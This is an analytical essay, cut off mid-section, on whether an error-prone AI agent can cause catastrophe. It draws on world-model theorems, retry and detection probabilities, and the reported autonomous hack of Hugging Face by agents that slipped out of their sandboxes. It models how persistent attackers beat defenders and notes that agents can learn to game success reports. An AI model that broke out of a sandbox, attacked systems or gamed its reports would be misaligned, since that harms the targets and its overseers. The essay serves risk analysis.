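# Does an AI system need an accurate world model to cause a catastrophe, or only persistent trial and error?

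## What is the argument that unreliable AI cannot cause a catastrophe?

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems built on large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, make frequent mistakes. They present false statements as fact, which researchers call hallucination, and they fail at easy tasks just after succeeding at hard ones. Since 2023, researchers, company heads and politicians have argued in public over whether such systems could do harm on a very large scale, up to human extinction. One argument that they could not is that a catastrophe would take a long series of correct steps, and a system that so often gets single steps wrong will not complete the series.

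Set out in premises, the argument runs as follows:

1. Today's AI models often err, and in particular they often mispredict what their own actions will do.
2. A catastrophe takes many correct steps, in a world unlike the one the model met in training.
3. Errors add up over the steps, so a flawless run becomes less likely the longer it has to be.
4. Therefore such models cannot bring a catastrophe about.

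The argument can apply even to capable models, as long as they have some chance of error at each step and nothing corrects the errors along the way. It relies heavily on the situation being unfamiliar to the model. No AI system has ever caused a catastrophe, so no training data shows a model how to do it, and people who notice an attack change the conditions while it is under way.

One weakness of this argument is that its premises are about probabilities, so they can support the claim that a catastrophe is very unlikely on any one run, but not that it is impossible. How that probability grows over many runs requires a separate calculation.

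### The terms

An agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps. At each step it might run a command, use a website or send a message, and it uses the result to choose the next step. Its reliability at a task is the share of its attempts that succeed under given conditions. An agent that gets into a certain server on one try in ten has a reliability of 10 per cent at that task, but its reliability may be quite different for another server. Persistence means continuing to try after failures, by the same or other means, and an unreliable agent can still be very persistent.

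Feedback is information from the world about whether an action worked, such as an error message or a successful login. A verifier is a check that distinguishes successful attempts from failed ones. With feedback, an agent can work by trial and error, keeping what works and dropping what fails, even if it has no internal representation of why.

The most contested term is "world model". Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks and now chairs AMI Labs, which develops world models. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), he defines a world model as a model that predicts the state of the world at time *t* + 1, given the state at time *t* and an action the system might take. A system with a world model can plan by searching for a sequence of actions that it predicts will lead to a goal state.

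LeCun uses "world model" to mean a component that engineers build to make predictions. For judging danger, it is more useful to define a world model loosely, as whatever in a system lets it predict the results of an action. It may be implicit in a network trained only to continue text, and it may be accurate about some things and wrong about others. For example, an agent might be very good at predicting what a command will do to a computer but very bad at predicting how the computer's owner will respond. (There is a theorem about whether competence across many goals requires an accurate world model.) A world model can also change. LeCun describes babies of about eight months throwing toys from a highchair to watch them fall, and says that future AI systems should do something similar when their predictions are uncertain, by taking the action, observing the result and correcting the model.

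In late 2026, AI agents often finish software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. In July 2026, agents belonging to OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, autonomously hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models (Forlini, 2026, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*).

### How large is a catastrophe?

In this argument, a catastrophe is harm on the scale of mass death or many billions of dollars in damage. The California law *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) sets a lower threshold. It applies to developers of "frontier models", which are general-purpose models trained using more than 10^26 computing operations. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work with such a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or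 loss, in a single incident.

The incident must also involve the model doing one of the following:

- giving expert-level assistance with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carrying out, with no meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human had committed it;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

This threshold is far below extinction, since fifty-one serious injuries would pass it. Catastrophe in this sense also differs from a general loss of human control, in which people can no longer correct or stop AI systems at all. Such a loss is a condition rather than an amount of damage, and it could begin without any deaths. The statute deals only with control of individual models. A model evading control counts towards a catastrophic risk only where harm above the threshold could follow. Separately,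 the statute lists loss of control of a model as a "critical safety incident" if it causes death or bodily injury, with no minimum number of victims.

The differences matter because a smaller harm may take fewer steps. Even if unreliable AI cannot cause extinction, it may still be able to injure 51 people or cause a billion dollars in damage.

### Who holds which premise

The best-known sceptics hold parts of the argument, and it would be unfair to any of them to assign them the whole.

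LeCun is the clearest source for the premise that models mispredict the results of their actions. In a lecture on 1 April 2026, he said that almost none of today's agentic systems can predict the outcome of what they do. He called this "a very bad way to produce an action" and added that "it might be dangerous" (Brown University, *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI*, 2026). In Seoul on 12 October, he asked how anyone can make sure that a system will act safely or accomplish its task if it cannot predict consequences (Nam, *AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model*, 2026).

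The argument from unreliability rests on the reassuring point that a system that cannot predict what its actions will do may well fail at its task. It leaves out that such a system may also do things nobody wanted, which LeCun called dangerous, just as a blindfolded driver is unlikely to reach a chosen address but rather likely to hit something on the way.

LeCun also supports the premise about unfamiliar surroundings. He told Manyika that language models answer common questions well, but there is always a long tail of questions outside their training, and "then you get nonsense". In Seoul he said that the approach excels at predictable sequences such as code and mathematics, while most information in the real world is far less predictable. He added that there are still no robots that can do what a 10-year-old can, and no cars that drive themselves everywhere without human help. These physical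 examples bear less on an attack that runs entirely through computers, because LeCun grants that the models are good at code. But he also insisted that a system acting in the digital world needs to predict consequences too.

The best-known form of the premise that errors add up also comes from LeCun. If each token (a word or piece of a word) has an independent chance *e* of an error that nothing can repair, the chance that a text of *n* tokens is entirely correct is (1 − *e*)^*n*. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, traces this formula to a 2022 paper by LeCun. According to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*, he used it at a New York University seminar as part of a case that language models "are not controllable", rather than as reassurance about their safety.

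LeCun comes closest to the argument's conclusion in other remarks from Seoul, reported in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박* (박, 2026). He said that AI taking over the world is science fiction and that current AI is not smart enough to control humanity. But takeover is only one kind of catastrophe. He also gave reasons unrelated to unreliability, saying that developers can tune models to withhold dangerous answers, that progress will be gradual, and that with proper safety standards AI development is safer than building jet aircraft.

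His view of the Hugging Face attack is similar. He told Forlini that he had "zero concerns" about the recent incidents and that they were "totally preventable". In his account, the agents did what people had asked, and the fault lay with "leaky" sandboxes, the closed environments that should have kept the agents away from outside systems. He may be right, but his explanation implies that the agents were competent. It also makes safety depend on people building good sandboxes and improving them as agents become more capable, whereas the argument from unreliability is that people would be safe without them.

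In *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues argue that extinction by a rogue AI is "extremely unlikely". Their essay, published in the magazine *Noema*, responds to a statement of 30 May 2023 in which the Center for AI Safety, a research group in San Francisco, called for making the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. They note that current models hallucinate and sometimes fail at causal inference, but their argument does not depend on these faults. They suppose, for the sake of argument, that progress removes the faults and produces a superintelligence, a system better than people at almost any cognitive task. Even this system, they argue, would depend on people for power, chips and raw materials until somebody had automated everything from mining to data-centre construction. It could kill on a large scale if it controlled weapons of mass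 destruction, but governments would first have to build such weapons and hand them over. People could intervene at each stage.

The essay supports the premise that extinction takes many steps, though most of the obstacles it names are outside the machine. But its claims about unreliability count against the argument. Richards and colleagues write that AI could be implicated in the deaths of many people, "potentially even millions", for instance through unexpected behaviour in an autonomous nuclear strike system, and that such events are more likely with "flawed, not-so-intelligent AI systems" than with superintelligent ones. Their example is the doomsday machine in the film *Dr. Strangelove*, which has almost no world model and sets off its bombs whenever a fixed list of circumstances occurs.

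Gary Marcus, a scientist and author, shares LeCun's low opinion of language models as a road to human-level AI, but sees it as a reason for alarm. His 2023 essay *AI risk ≠ AGI risk* named the danger from mediocre AI that is unreliable but widely used "MAI risk". He wrote that the critical variable "is not intelligence but power", and that power often comes down to access, since one idiot with the nuclear codes could in principle destroy the world. When he wrote the essay, GPT-4 was new and a start-up called Adept had just raised $350 million to connect language models to ordinary software. His near-term worry was mainly what criminals and terrorists might do with the models.

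By the autumn of 2026, Marcus was worried about the agents themselves. *AI agent incident toll has risen to tens of thousands* (Marcus, 2026) cited an Axios report of at least tens of thousands of incidents, most of them not known to have caused real-world harm. Two weeks later, in *We must recall open-ended AI agents with internet access from the market* (2026), he wrote that the current generation of agents "simply cannot be trusted" and called for their removal from sale, as with a car that has defective brakes. The incident count does not settle the dispute. None of the incidents was a catastrophe, and a defender of the argument can fairly ask why tens of thousands of them have not produced one. One reply, suggested by Marcus's comparison, is that a manufacturer recalls a car with defective brakes without waiting for the worst crash.

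### Three claims in one sentence

"Unreliable AI cannot cause a catastrophe" can mean at least three things, and people often run them together.

The claim can mean that unreliable AI cannot cause serious accidents. Neither LeCun nor the *Noema* essay supports this, and it is hard to defend, since errors cause accidents. How bad an accident gets depends largely on what people have connected the system to. If a model's output goes straight to a weapon, one wrong output may cause a serious accident. The premise that a catastrophe requires many correct steps does not apply here, because people already took those steps when they built the weapon and connected the model to it. The California definition does not obviously cover this case, because a system that makes a mistake in its assigned role has not given weapons advice, carried out a cyberattack or evaded anyone's control.

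The argument can also be that unreliable AI cannot help people do great harm. It loses most of its force when people can tell the model's good answers from its bad ones, because they can use the good ones and discard the rest. A criminal who sends out fraudulent messages, for example, soon learns which ones get replies. The argument keeps some of its force when errors are harder to detect, since someone without training who follows a long technical procedure may not notice a wrong line in it until the whole procedure fails.

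The sentence can also mean that an unreliable AI cannot carry out a harmful campaign of its own over weeks or months with nobody to correct it. This reading fits the premises best, because such a campaign has many steps, later steps depend on earlier ones, and the people opposing it react. It is also the closest to LeCun's remark about controlling humanity. In the Hugging Face attack, agents broke into a real company's systems without a person directing them, which is a small part of what such a campaign would need.

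An unreliable system might still do great harm in three ways. A persistent agent can keep trying until an attempt succeeds, so no single attempt has to be likely to work. People can believe a model's confident falsehoods and act on them, carrying out the difficult steps themselves. An agent can also learn from the results of its actions, so that its error rate falls as the task goes on.

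## Does competence across many goals require an accurate world model?

The argument from unreliability assumes that AI models mispredict the effects of their own actions. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved in *General agents contain world models* that an agent able to pursue a wide range of long goals must have learned an accurate model of its environment, even if nobody designed it to have one. An AI system that cannot predict the results of its actions therefore cannot be competent at a wide range of long tasks. This seems to help the sceptics, because a catastrophe might require that kind of competence. But the theorem has conditions, and some worrying ways of doing harm do not meet them.

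The idea that good control requires a model dates back at least to 1970, when Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published a theorem titled "Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". Richens and colleagues at Google DeepMind argue that it proves much less than its title suggests. The theorem shows that, under strong assumptions, the best controller follows a fixed rule that assigns an action to each situation. Conant and Ashby counted any such rule as a model, even one that assigns the same action to every situation. Richens and colleagues use a stricter test, under which an agent has a world model only if somebody could work out from its behaviour how the environment responds to each action.

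### The environment, the goals and the agent

The environment in the proof is a controlled Markov process. It has a finite number of states, such as the possible positions of a robot and the things around it. At each step the agent takes an action, and the probability *P* of each possible next state depends only on the present state and the action. A complete world model is an estimate of *P*, with limited error, for every combination of state, action and next state. The proof assumes that the agent always sees the true state, that the probabilities stay the same over time, and that the agent can get from any state to any other.

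The simplest goals are to reach a certain state, or to take a certain action in that state, either now, at the next step or eventually. A longer goal is a sequence of these simple goals, and the system must achieve all of them in order. The depth *n* of a goal is the number of simple goals in the sequence. A goal can also allow alternatives. For example, a maintenance robot's goal might be either to repair a broken machine, through a fixed sequence of actions that must all succeed, or to find an engineer and report the fault.

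The agent is a policy, a rule that takes the goal and the history so far and returns the next action. Its failure rate, *δ*, is measured relative to the best possible agent. If the best agent would achieve a goal 80 per cent of the time, an agent with *δ* = 0.5 must achieve it at least 40 per cent of the time. It must meet the same relative standard on every goal up to depth *n*. Because *δ* is relative, an agent with *δ* = 0.5 may fail 199 times in 200 on a goal so hard that even the best agent succeeds only once in 100 attempts.

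### How choices reveal probabilities

Richens and colleagues recover the agent's model by offering it a series of either-or choices and recording only its first action in each. Suppose a push opens a sticking door with probability 0.3. The agent can achieve its goal in two ways, and its first action commits it to one of them. If it starts with action A, it must then push the door ten times, returning to it after each push, and the door must open at most *k* times. If it starts with action B, the door must open more than *k* times in the ten pushes. A questioner can raise *k* step by step to find where the agent switches from B to A.

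| *k* | Chance of at most *k* openings | Chance of more than *k* openings | Best agent picks | Agent with *δ* = 0.5 may pick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 85% | B | B |
| 2 | 38% | 62% | B | A or B |
| 3 | 65% | 35% | A | A or B |
| 4 | 85% | 15% | A | A |

The best agent switches at *k* = 3, which gives the correct estimate of 0.3 (three openings in ten pushes). An agent with *δ* = 0.5 may pick the worse alternative whenever it is at least half as likely as the better one. It can therefore switch at 2, 3 or 4, so the estimate lies between 0.2 and 0.4. The questioner infers this estimate from the agent's choices, so the agent need not store the number 0.3 anywhere in readable form. The questioner can recover every other probability in the environment in the same way.

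More pushes give a sharper estimate. A test with *m* pushes has a depth of 2*m* + 1, since after its first action the agent must reach the door and get a result *m* times. The number of openings follows the binomial distribution, with mean *mP* and standard deviation √(*mP*(1 − *P*)). A standard inequality, the one-sided form of Chebyshev's, keeps the switching point within 1/√(1 − *δ*) standard deviations of the mean. Dividing by *m*, and replacing *m* with (*n* − 1)/2, gives Theorem 1:

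error in the recovered *P* ≤ √[ 2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − *δ*)) ]

For *P* = 0.5 and *δ* = 0.5, the bound is about 0.14 when *n* = 51 and about 0.045 when *n* = 501. Even with *δ* = 0.9, which lets the agent succeed only a tenth as often as the best agent, the bound at *n* = 501 is 0.1.

An agent that fails so often must still have such an accurate model because a wrong estimate does much more damage over a long goal than over a short one. Suppose an agent acts as if a probability were 0.65 when it is really 0.5. It would accept a bet on more than 15 openings in 25 pushes, and it would win about 11 per cent of the time. It would also accept a bet on more than 150 openings in 250 pushes, but it would win less than once in a thousand times, and the alternative it turned down would be almost certain to succeed. Even *δ* = 0.99 does not allow a mistake that bad. Frequent failure is therefore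 weak evidence of a poor world model, at least when the tasks are long and the best possible agent would often fail at them too.

The guarantee is much weaker for rare outcomes. For *P* = 0.001, with *n* = 51 and *δ* = 0.5, the error bound is about 0.009, which is nine times the true value. An agent at this level can treat the outcome as impossible and lose almost nothing, because there is a 97.5 per cent chance that it never happens in 25 trials. The agent would have to handle goals of depth about 4,000 to bring the bound down to the true value, and about 400,000 to bring it down to a tenth of that. Richens and colleagues conclude that agents need not learn such rare transitions. Serious accidents are often rare outcomes of routine actions, so an agent could be good at its job and have no model of the accident it might cause.

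### Tests on agents that break the rules

Few real agents could meet a standard that covers every goal, so Richens and colleagues also tested their method on agents that fell short of it. They trained agents in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions, using between 500 and 10,000 random steps, with ten agents for each amount of training. All the agents failed completely at some goals, so Theorem 1 guaranteed nothing about them, but a simplified version of the method still recovered the probabilities quite well. With the maximum depth set at 50, the average error was 0.157 for the least trained agents and 0.034 for the most trained.

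The agents in this experiment planned with an explicit world model that they had built from the random steps. The experiment shows that questioning an agent can recover a model it has, even when the agent is far from perfect. It does not test whether a language model, or any other agent without a built-in world model, acquires one.

### Agents that pursue only immediate results

Theorem 2 concerns what Richens and colleagues call myopic agents, which pursue only goals that their next action will settle. An agent can be optimal at all such goals without a world model, and studying its choices would not let anyone put a limit on even one probability. The agent only has to know which action is best. It will choose an action that works 90 per cent of the time over one that works 80 per cent of the time, and it will make the same choice if the figures are 2 and 1 per cent. The proof uses an environment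 in which all actions have the same effects. Any choice is then optimal, so the agent's choices are consistent with every possible value of *P*.

An agent that works through a long task by always taking the step that looks best at the moment is similar to the myopic agent. It should do well when each good step leads to the next, as when one stolen password gives access to a file that contains another, but badly when an attractive early step ruins a later one, for example by setting off an alarm.

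### Which harmful systems fall outside the theorem

Theorem 1 is about the information in an agent's policy. As Richens and colleagues point out, it does not prove that the agent uses this information to plan, and it does not settle what the agent knows in any deeper sense.

A more important limit is that the theorem requires competence at a diverse set of goals. The proof needs only a small set of tests for each probability, rather than every goal of depth *n*, but together those tests cover the whole environment. An agent that pursues a single goal can succeed with far less information. *How much information does an optimal policy contain about its environment?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, explains a theorem that quantifies this for an agent that maximises one fixed reward. If an observer who knows nothing about the environment sees the agent's whole policy, and that policy is optimal,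 the observer gains a number of bits equal to the number of states times the base-2 logarithm of the number of actions. With 20 states and 5 actions, as in the experiment by Richens and colleagues, this is about 46 bits. A general environment of that size has 1,900 independent probabilities, and specifying even one of them exactly could take infinitely many bits.

The post gives the example of a mouse that has learned yellow boxes contain cheese and blue boxes do not. The mouse needs to know this, but it can be ignorant of almost everything else. A system that is good at one harmful thing could be equally ignorant, and the doomsday machine in *Dr. Strangelove* is an extreme case.

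Together with the sceptics' premise, the theorem rules out a generally competent agent with a bad world model, but not a narrowly competent one. How broad an agent's competence must be to cause a catastrophe depends on the catastrophe. Wiping out humanity against organised resistance might require nearly the generality in the theorem, while an attack that does a billion dollars of damage through one widely used piece of software might require less.

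Uneven competence is unavoidable for some agents. *World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that choose actions using only the current state and the goal, with no memory of earlier steps. It proves that unless such an agent is optimal, for any failure rate below 1, there is a sufficiently long, or deep, goal on which the agent fails at least that often. These non-optimal agents cannot satisfy the condition of Theorem 1 at every depth. The proof does not directly cover language-model agents, which usually keep a record of what they have done.

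Lu and colleagues propose to certify an agent's model one transition at a time, using goals whose best possible success rate depends on a single probability. For *δ* below 0.5, they prove that the error in that probability is at most

1 / (2(*n* + 1)(1 − 2*δ*)) + *δP*(1 − *P*) / (1 − 2*δ*)

The first term shrinks as the goals get longer, but the second does not, so the procedure can never precisely certify the model of an agent that fails too often on these goals. The procedure also takes the true probability as an input, so it can only check an agent's model where people already know that probability. They often won't know it for the actions that worry them most.

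Their work supports the more realistic view that an agent needs an accurate model of only some parts of its environment. Many tasks on the web depend on one critical step, such as logging in or submitting a checkout form. An agent that models this step well can succeed "despite having a completely wrong model of irrelevant dynamics". Those dynamics may still matter a great deal to other people. The agents that attacked Hugging Face combined accurate knowledge of computers with a false belief.

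The theorem also excludes irreversible harm, because it assumes that the agent can get from any state to any other, and no agent can undo a death or an extinction. Every test in the proof requires the agent to repeat an action many times and return to the same state in between, which is impossible for an irreversible action such as launching a missile. An agent could therefore be competent at every reversible task and still be very wrong about irreversible ones.

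The assumption of constant probabilities raises a similar problem. Defenders react, so an action that worked yesterday may fail today. Including the defenders' knowledge and plans in the environment's state could address this, but the theorem would then require the agent to see all of that as well.

### What the 2026 extension changes

Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, showed that the agent does not have to see the true state, as long as its goals still refer to true states. This covers even an agent to which every state looks the same, because only the first decision in the either-or tests takes any knowledge. After that, the agent can wander at random until it happens to reach the door and push it, which works as well as any other method because the tests have no time limit. The agent has to know how often the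 door opens but not where the door is, and it may achieve its goal without noticing. Cifuentes adds that the result might fail if delay were penalized.

The result fails if the goals refer only to what the agent observes. When every state looks the same, for example, an agent can be optimal at all such goals without any model of how the world works. People often judge AI agents in roughly this way, by whether a test passes or a page shows a success message. The problem also affects agents that learn from reward. An agent can become very good at producing the right report even if it has a poor model of what the report describes.

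Cifuentes also extended the theorem to agents that choose partly at random, as language models usually do, but only if *δ* is below 0.5. An agent that tosses a coin to decide between A and B will achieve at least half the best possible success rate on every test, yet its choices contain no information. The examples above with *δ* = 0.5 or more therefore hold only for agents that never randomise, which considerably weakens the surprising conclusion about agents that fail often. The limit comes from the either-or form of the tests, so a different proof might avoid it. Even when *δ* is below 0.5, the guarantee is looser for agents that may randomise. For *P* = 0.5, *δ* = 0.25 and a depth of 51, their bound is about 0.22, compared with 0.12 for agents that do not.

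In another respect, the extension strengthens the theorem. In the original tests, the number of acceptable sequences of openings and non-openings grows exponentially with the number of pushes. Cifuentes showed that tests with only two acceptable sequences are enough for agents that do not randomise, again with *δ* below 0.5. An agent can therefore be much less general than Richens and colleagues assumed and still need an accurate model.

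### When an agent can try again

The condition that matters most for persistent agents is that only one attempt is allowed. In discussing how such abilities might have evolved, Richens and colleagues remark that a creature would need a world model if it had to solve these tasks "without repeated attempts", perhaps because a failure could kill it. The either-or test works only because the first choice is final. An agent that could try A, see it fail, and then try B would not need to know which was more likely to succeed.

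Richens and colleagues also accept that some environments are too complex for anyone to learn a good enough model in advance. They write that an agent in such an environment will have to learn partly as it goes, at a speed limited by how fast it can interact with the environment.

### Competence without a model

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, designed robots that responded to the world without predicting it. In his 1991 paper "Intelligence without representation", he argued that the world is its own best model, since a robot that can keep looking at its surroundings does not need to store a description of them. His robots ran several simple behaviours at once, such as avoiding obstacles, wandering and heading towards distant places.

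Brooks's position was less extreme than the title suggests. In a passage reprinted in *Intelligence without Representation: A Historical Perspective*, he noted that critics often attacked the paper for "advocating absolutely no representation". Elsewhere he said he was opposing the assumption in traditional AI that a system needs an "objective model of the world" in which it identifies separate objects and tracks them over time.

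Richens and colleagues present their theorem as an answer to Brooks, and conclude that a general agent must learn a world model. The theorem concerns a great many long goals and a choice that the agent makes before it has seen any results. Brooks's robots pursued a few goals and constantly took in fresh information, so the theorem does not refute what he showed with them. The two sides also define "world model" differently. Brooks was arguing against models that engineers build in, while Richens and colleagues count any policy from which a questioner could recover the probabilities. Zhu (2026) observes in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* that the term still has several meanings, and on some of them a policy that was never meant to predict anything can contain an implicit model.

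The philosopher Daniel Dennett called the more general idea "competence without comprehension". In *A Perfect and Beautiful Machine* (2012), he credited its discovery to both Charles Darwin and Alan Turing. Before Turing, computers were people who did calculations for a living, and they had to understand mathematics. Turing realised that a machine could do the same work in mechanical steps that required no understanding. The essay's title comes from one of Darwin's critics, who complained in 1868 that, according to the theory of evolution, "it is not requisite to know how to make" a perfect and beautiful machine in order to make one. In *Darwin's "Strange Inversion of Reasoning"*, Dennett accepts the complaint as an accurate description of what Darwin had found.

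Natural selection produces intricate designs without a designer. Organisms vary, some leave more offspring than others, and the offspring inherit the traits that helped. Nothing in this process predicts what a new variant will do. Most people before Darwin assumed that such designs required a designer. *Decoupling Design from Darwinian and Skinnerian Selection* retells the theologian William Paley's argument that living things, like watches, are so intricate that they must have had a maker. The essay *How Was Nature Able to Discover Its Own Laws—Twice?* notes that biologists have traditionally viewed selection as a "blind algorithmic process", although it argues that selection is only part of the explanation. It adds that simple organisms exploit the laws of nature without knowing that those laws exist.

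The bacterium that caused the Black Death, a product of natural selection, killed tens of millions of people in the fourteenth century without any model of towns, trade routes or human bodies. So something can cause mass death without having an accurate world model.

But selection works under conditions that an AI agent may not have. It can take millions of generations and lose almost every variant it produces, because the survivors carry on. It also cannot reach an outcome when every intermediate step is fatal, or prepare for a situation that has not yet arisen, whereas a human attacker with a good model of the target could do both.

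Dennett's point is compatible with the theorem, because a process can lack a world model and still produce things that have one, as natural selection did when it produced humans without any foresight of its own. Richens and colleagues suggest that the risk of death could explain why humans evolved world models, because an animal that has to get varied tasks right the first time needs to predict what its actions will do, while a population of bacteria can lose most of its members and recover. AI agents can be in either position, depending on the task. An agent guessing a password on a copy of a system loses almost nothing when it guesses wrong, because it can reset the copy and try again. As Zhu points out, real environments often do not allow such easy attempts and resets, so trial and error from scratch may be impractical there.

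## When can repeated attempts make up for unreliability?

The premise that errors add up is based on multiplying the probabilities of success at each step. If an agent gets each step right 95 per cent of the time, and its success at one step does not depend on its success at the others, it has a 19 per cent chance (0.95^32) of getting 32 steps in a row right, and a 0.6 per cent chance of getting 100 right. LeCun uses the same calculation for unrepaired errors in a text.

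Suppose instead that the agent can check whether each step has worked and can attempt it up to three times. The probability of failing a step three times in a row is 1 in 8,000, so the agent's chance of completing all 32 steps rises to 99.6 per cent. On average, it makes only about 34 attempts instead of 32.

In general, if each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is

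1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

If each attempt independently succeeds with probability *p* = 0.1, the chance of at least one success is 65 per cent after 10 attempts, 90 per cent after 22 and 99 per cent after 44. When *p* is small, it takes about 3/*p* attempts to reach 95 per cent.

How much repeated attempts help depends heavily on when the agent can check its work. An agent that can check only after all 32 steps, and must start again if any failed, needs 26 complete runs for a 99.6 per cent chance of success. With 200 steps it would need about 28,500 runs on average, and with 1,000 steps about 2 × 10^22, which is more than any agent could complete. If it can check and repeat each step separately, it needs only about 1,050 attempts for all 1,000 steps. The argument from unreliability is therefore sound for long tasks with no checks along the way, but very weak when every step can be checked and repeated.

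### When a failure can end the campaign

These figures assume that failing costs nothing. Suppose that each failed attempt leads, with probability *d*, to the attacker being stopped for good. The attacker either succeeds at once, with probability *p*, or fails without being stopped, with probability (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*), and is then back where it started. The chance *S* that it ever succeeds therefore satisfies *S* = *p* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*)*S*, which gives

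*S* = *p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*d*)

| Success per attempt (*p*) | *d* = 0.001 | *d* = 0.01 | *d* = 0.1 | *d* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 91% | 50% | 9% | 2% |
| 10% | 99% | 92% | 53% | 18% |
| 50% | 99.9% | 99% | 91% | 67% |

Under the formula, unlimited attempts multiply the attacker's odds of success by 1/*d*. A 10 per cent chance is odds of 1 to 9. If only one failure in a hundred gets the attacker stopped, those odds become 100 to 9, or 92 per cent. If half of failures do, they become 2 to 9, or 18 per cent.

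The risk of being stopped compounds over several steps, just as the error rate does. Suppose an attacker has a 10 per cent chance of success per attempt at each of ten steps. If *d*, the chance of being stopped after a failed attempt, is 0.01, the attacker completes all ten steps 42 per cent of the time. If *d* is 0.1, it does so less than 0.2 per cent of the time. Sceptics could probably best repair their argument by saying that errors defeat a long campaign if they expose it, even when the attacker could easily have corrected them.

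The formula holds *d* and *p* constant, but in practice both can change. Defenders who have seen nine strange failures may be more likely to act on the tenth, while the attacker may have learned something from the first nine. The formula also covers only one attacker. Ten separate campaigns with an 18 per cent chance each would produce at least one success 87 per cent of the time, but only if stopping one doesn't help stop the others. If all ten rely on the same software flaw, a single repair could end them all. In practice, *d* depends on the defenders, including whether anybody reads the security logs.

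### Simon's safe

Checks can also help before a step is complete. In a classic example from *The Architecture of Complexity*, the economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon (1962) imagined a safe with ten dials, each with a hundred settings. Someone trying the 100^10 possible combinations blindly would have to go through half of them on average, or fifty billion billion. But if the safe is defective and each dial clicks when it reaches the right setting, a thief can set the dials one at a time, with about 50 trials for each and 500 in all.

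At one trial a second, the blind search would take about 1.6 trillion years and the search with clicks a little over eight minutes. Without the clicks, a machine that made a billion trials a second would still need about 1,600 years. Partial feedback matters far more here than the number of attempts. The difficulty of the whole task depends largely on the longest stretch without feedback. If only five of the dials click, the thief can set those in a few minutes but needs about five billion trials for the other five.

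The thief does not need to know how the lock works. With a perfect model of the lock, one trial would be enough, but 500 trials with almost no model are nearly as good in practice. Simon saw the same process when people prove theorems and solve puzzles. They try various paths, abandon most, and pursue those that show signs of progress. He concluded that the selectivity of such a search always comes from "some kind of feedback of information from the environment", either from the present attempt or from experience with similar problems.

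Designers can easily add or remove feedback that reveals when part of a guess is right, as login pages show. Suppose an attacker has 1,000 possible usernames and 1,000 possible passwords, and only one pair works. If the page displays "unknown user" for a wrong username and "wrong password" for a wrong password, the attacker needs about 1,000 attempts on average. If it displays the same message for both, the attacker needs about 500,000. This is why security guides recommend the vaguer message. Feedback can also be misleading. For example, some makers of combination locks cut false notches that feel like the correct setting.

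Simon warned that the safe example might exaggerate the benefit of feedback, because it treats all combinations as equally likely from the start. His other example in the same paper is more modest. Two watchmakers build watches of 1,000 parts, and each has a 1 per cent chance of being interrupted while adding a part. When interrupted, Tempus loses the whole unfinished watch, while Hora, who builds stable units of ten parts, loses only the unit in hand. Simon estimated that Tempus would take about 4,000 times as long per watch (an exact calculation gives about 2,000). Hora is no more careful or skilful than Tempus but keeps the finished units after an interruption. An intruder who keeps access to one machine after failing to reach the next has the same advantage.

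### Errors that repeat

The formula for *k* attempts assumes that the attempts are independent, and with AI models they often are not. A model that fails because of a chance error may well succeed on another attempt, but if it fails because it does not know something or has learned something false, it will probably fail again in the same way.

In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) measured how much repeated attempts help an AI model fix real software faults. They checked the fixes with each program's own tests. The model, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct, fixed 15.9 per cent of the faults with one attempt at each and 56 per cent with 250. The best single-attempt result at the time was 43 per cent, from a system built on stronger models.

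It was also much worse than the formula predicts. Five attempts fixed about 30 per cent of the faults. If every fault had had a 15.9 per cent chance of being fixed on each attempt, five attempts would have fixed 58 per cent, and 250 would have fixed practically all. The 15.9 per cent was an average over faults that varied widely in difficulty. The model could fix some easily, but 44 per cent were still unfixed after 250 attempts. The gap was wider for Gemma-2B, a very small model, on problems from programming contests. It solved 0.02 per cent in one attempt and 7.1 per cent in 10,000. If the attempts had been independent and every problem equally likely to be solved, it would have solved 86 per cent. The Pythia models, which had seen less code in training, solved none of these problems in 10,000 attempts.

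These models are well out of date, and current ones do far better on a first attempt. But the results show why an agent's average reliability is a poor guide to what it can do with repeated attempts. An agent that succeeds 10 per cent of the time might have a 10 per cent chance at every task, so 50 attempts would give it a 99.5 per cent chance of succeeding at least once at any of them. Or it might always succeed at a tenth of the tasks and never at the rest, and then repeated attempts wouldn't help. To tell these agents apart, a tester has to repeat the same task many times.

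The system also needs a way to recognise which attempts succeed. Brown and colleagues gave mathematics problems to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, another small model. At least one of 100 attempts contained the right answer for 82.9 per cent of the problems, and at least one of 10,000 did so for 98.4 per cent. But when they had to choose an answer without a key, by majority vote or by using another model to score the attempts, the largest improvement from 100 to 10,000 attempts was from 40.5 to 41.4 per cent of problems answered correctly.

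If a reliable check can identify the right answer, the model only has to produce it once. Voting needs no check, but it works only if the right answer is more common than any wrong one. If a model is right one time in ten and otherwise gives the same wrong answer, a reliable check has about a 90% chance of finding the right answer within 22 attempts, whereas adding more attempts to a vote makes the wrong answer more likely to win.

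### How much of a model's error is random

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tried to measure how much of a model's error varies from attempt to attempt. In most of their tests, they put the same question to the same model at least 30 times and split its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

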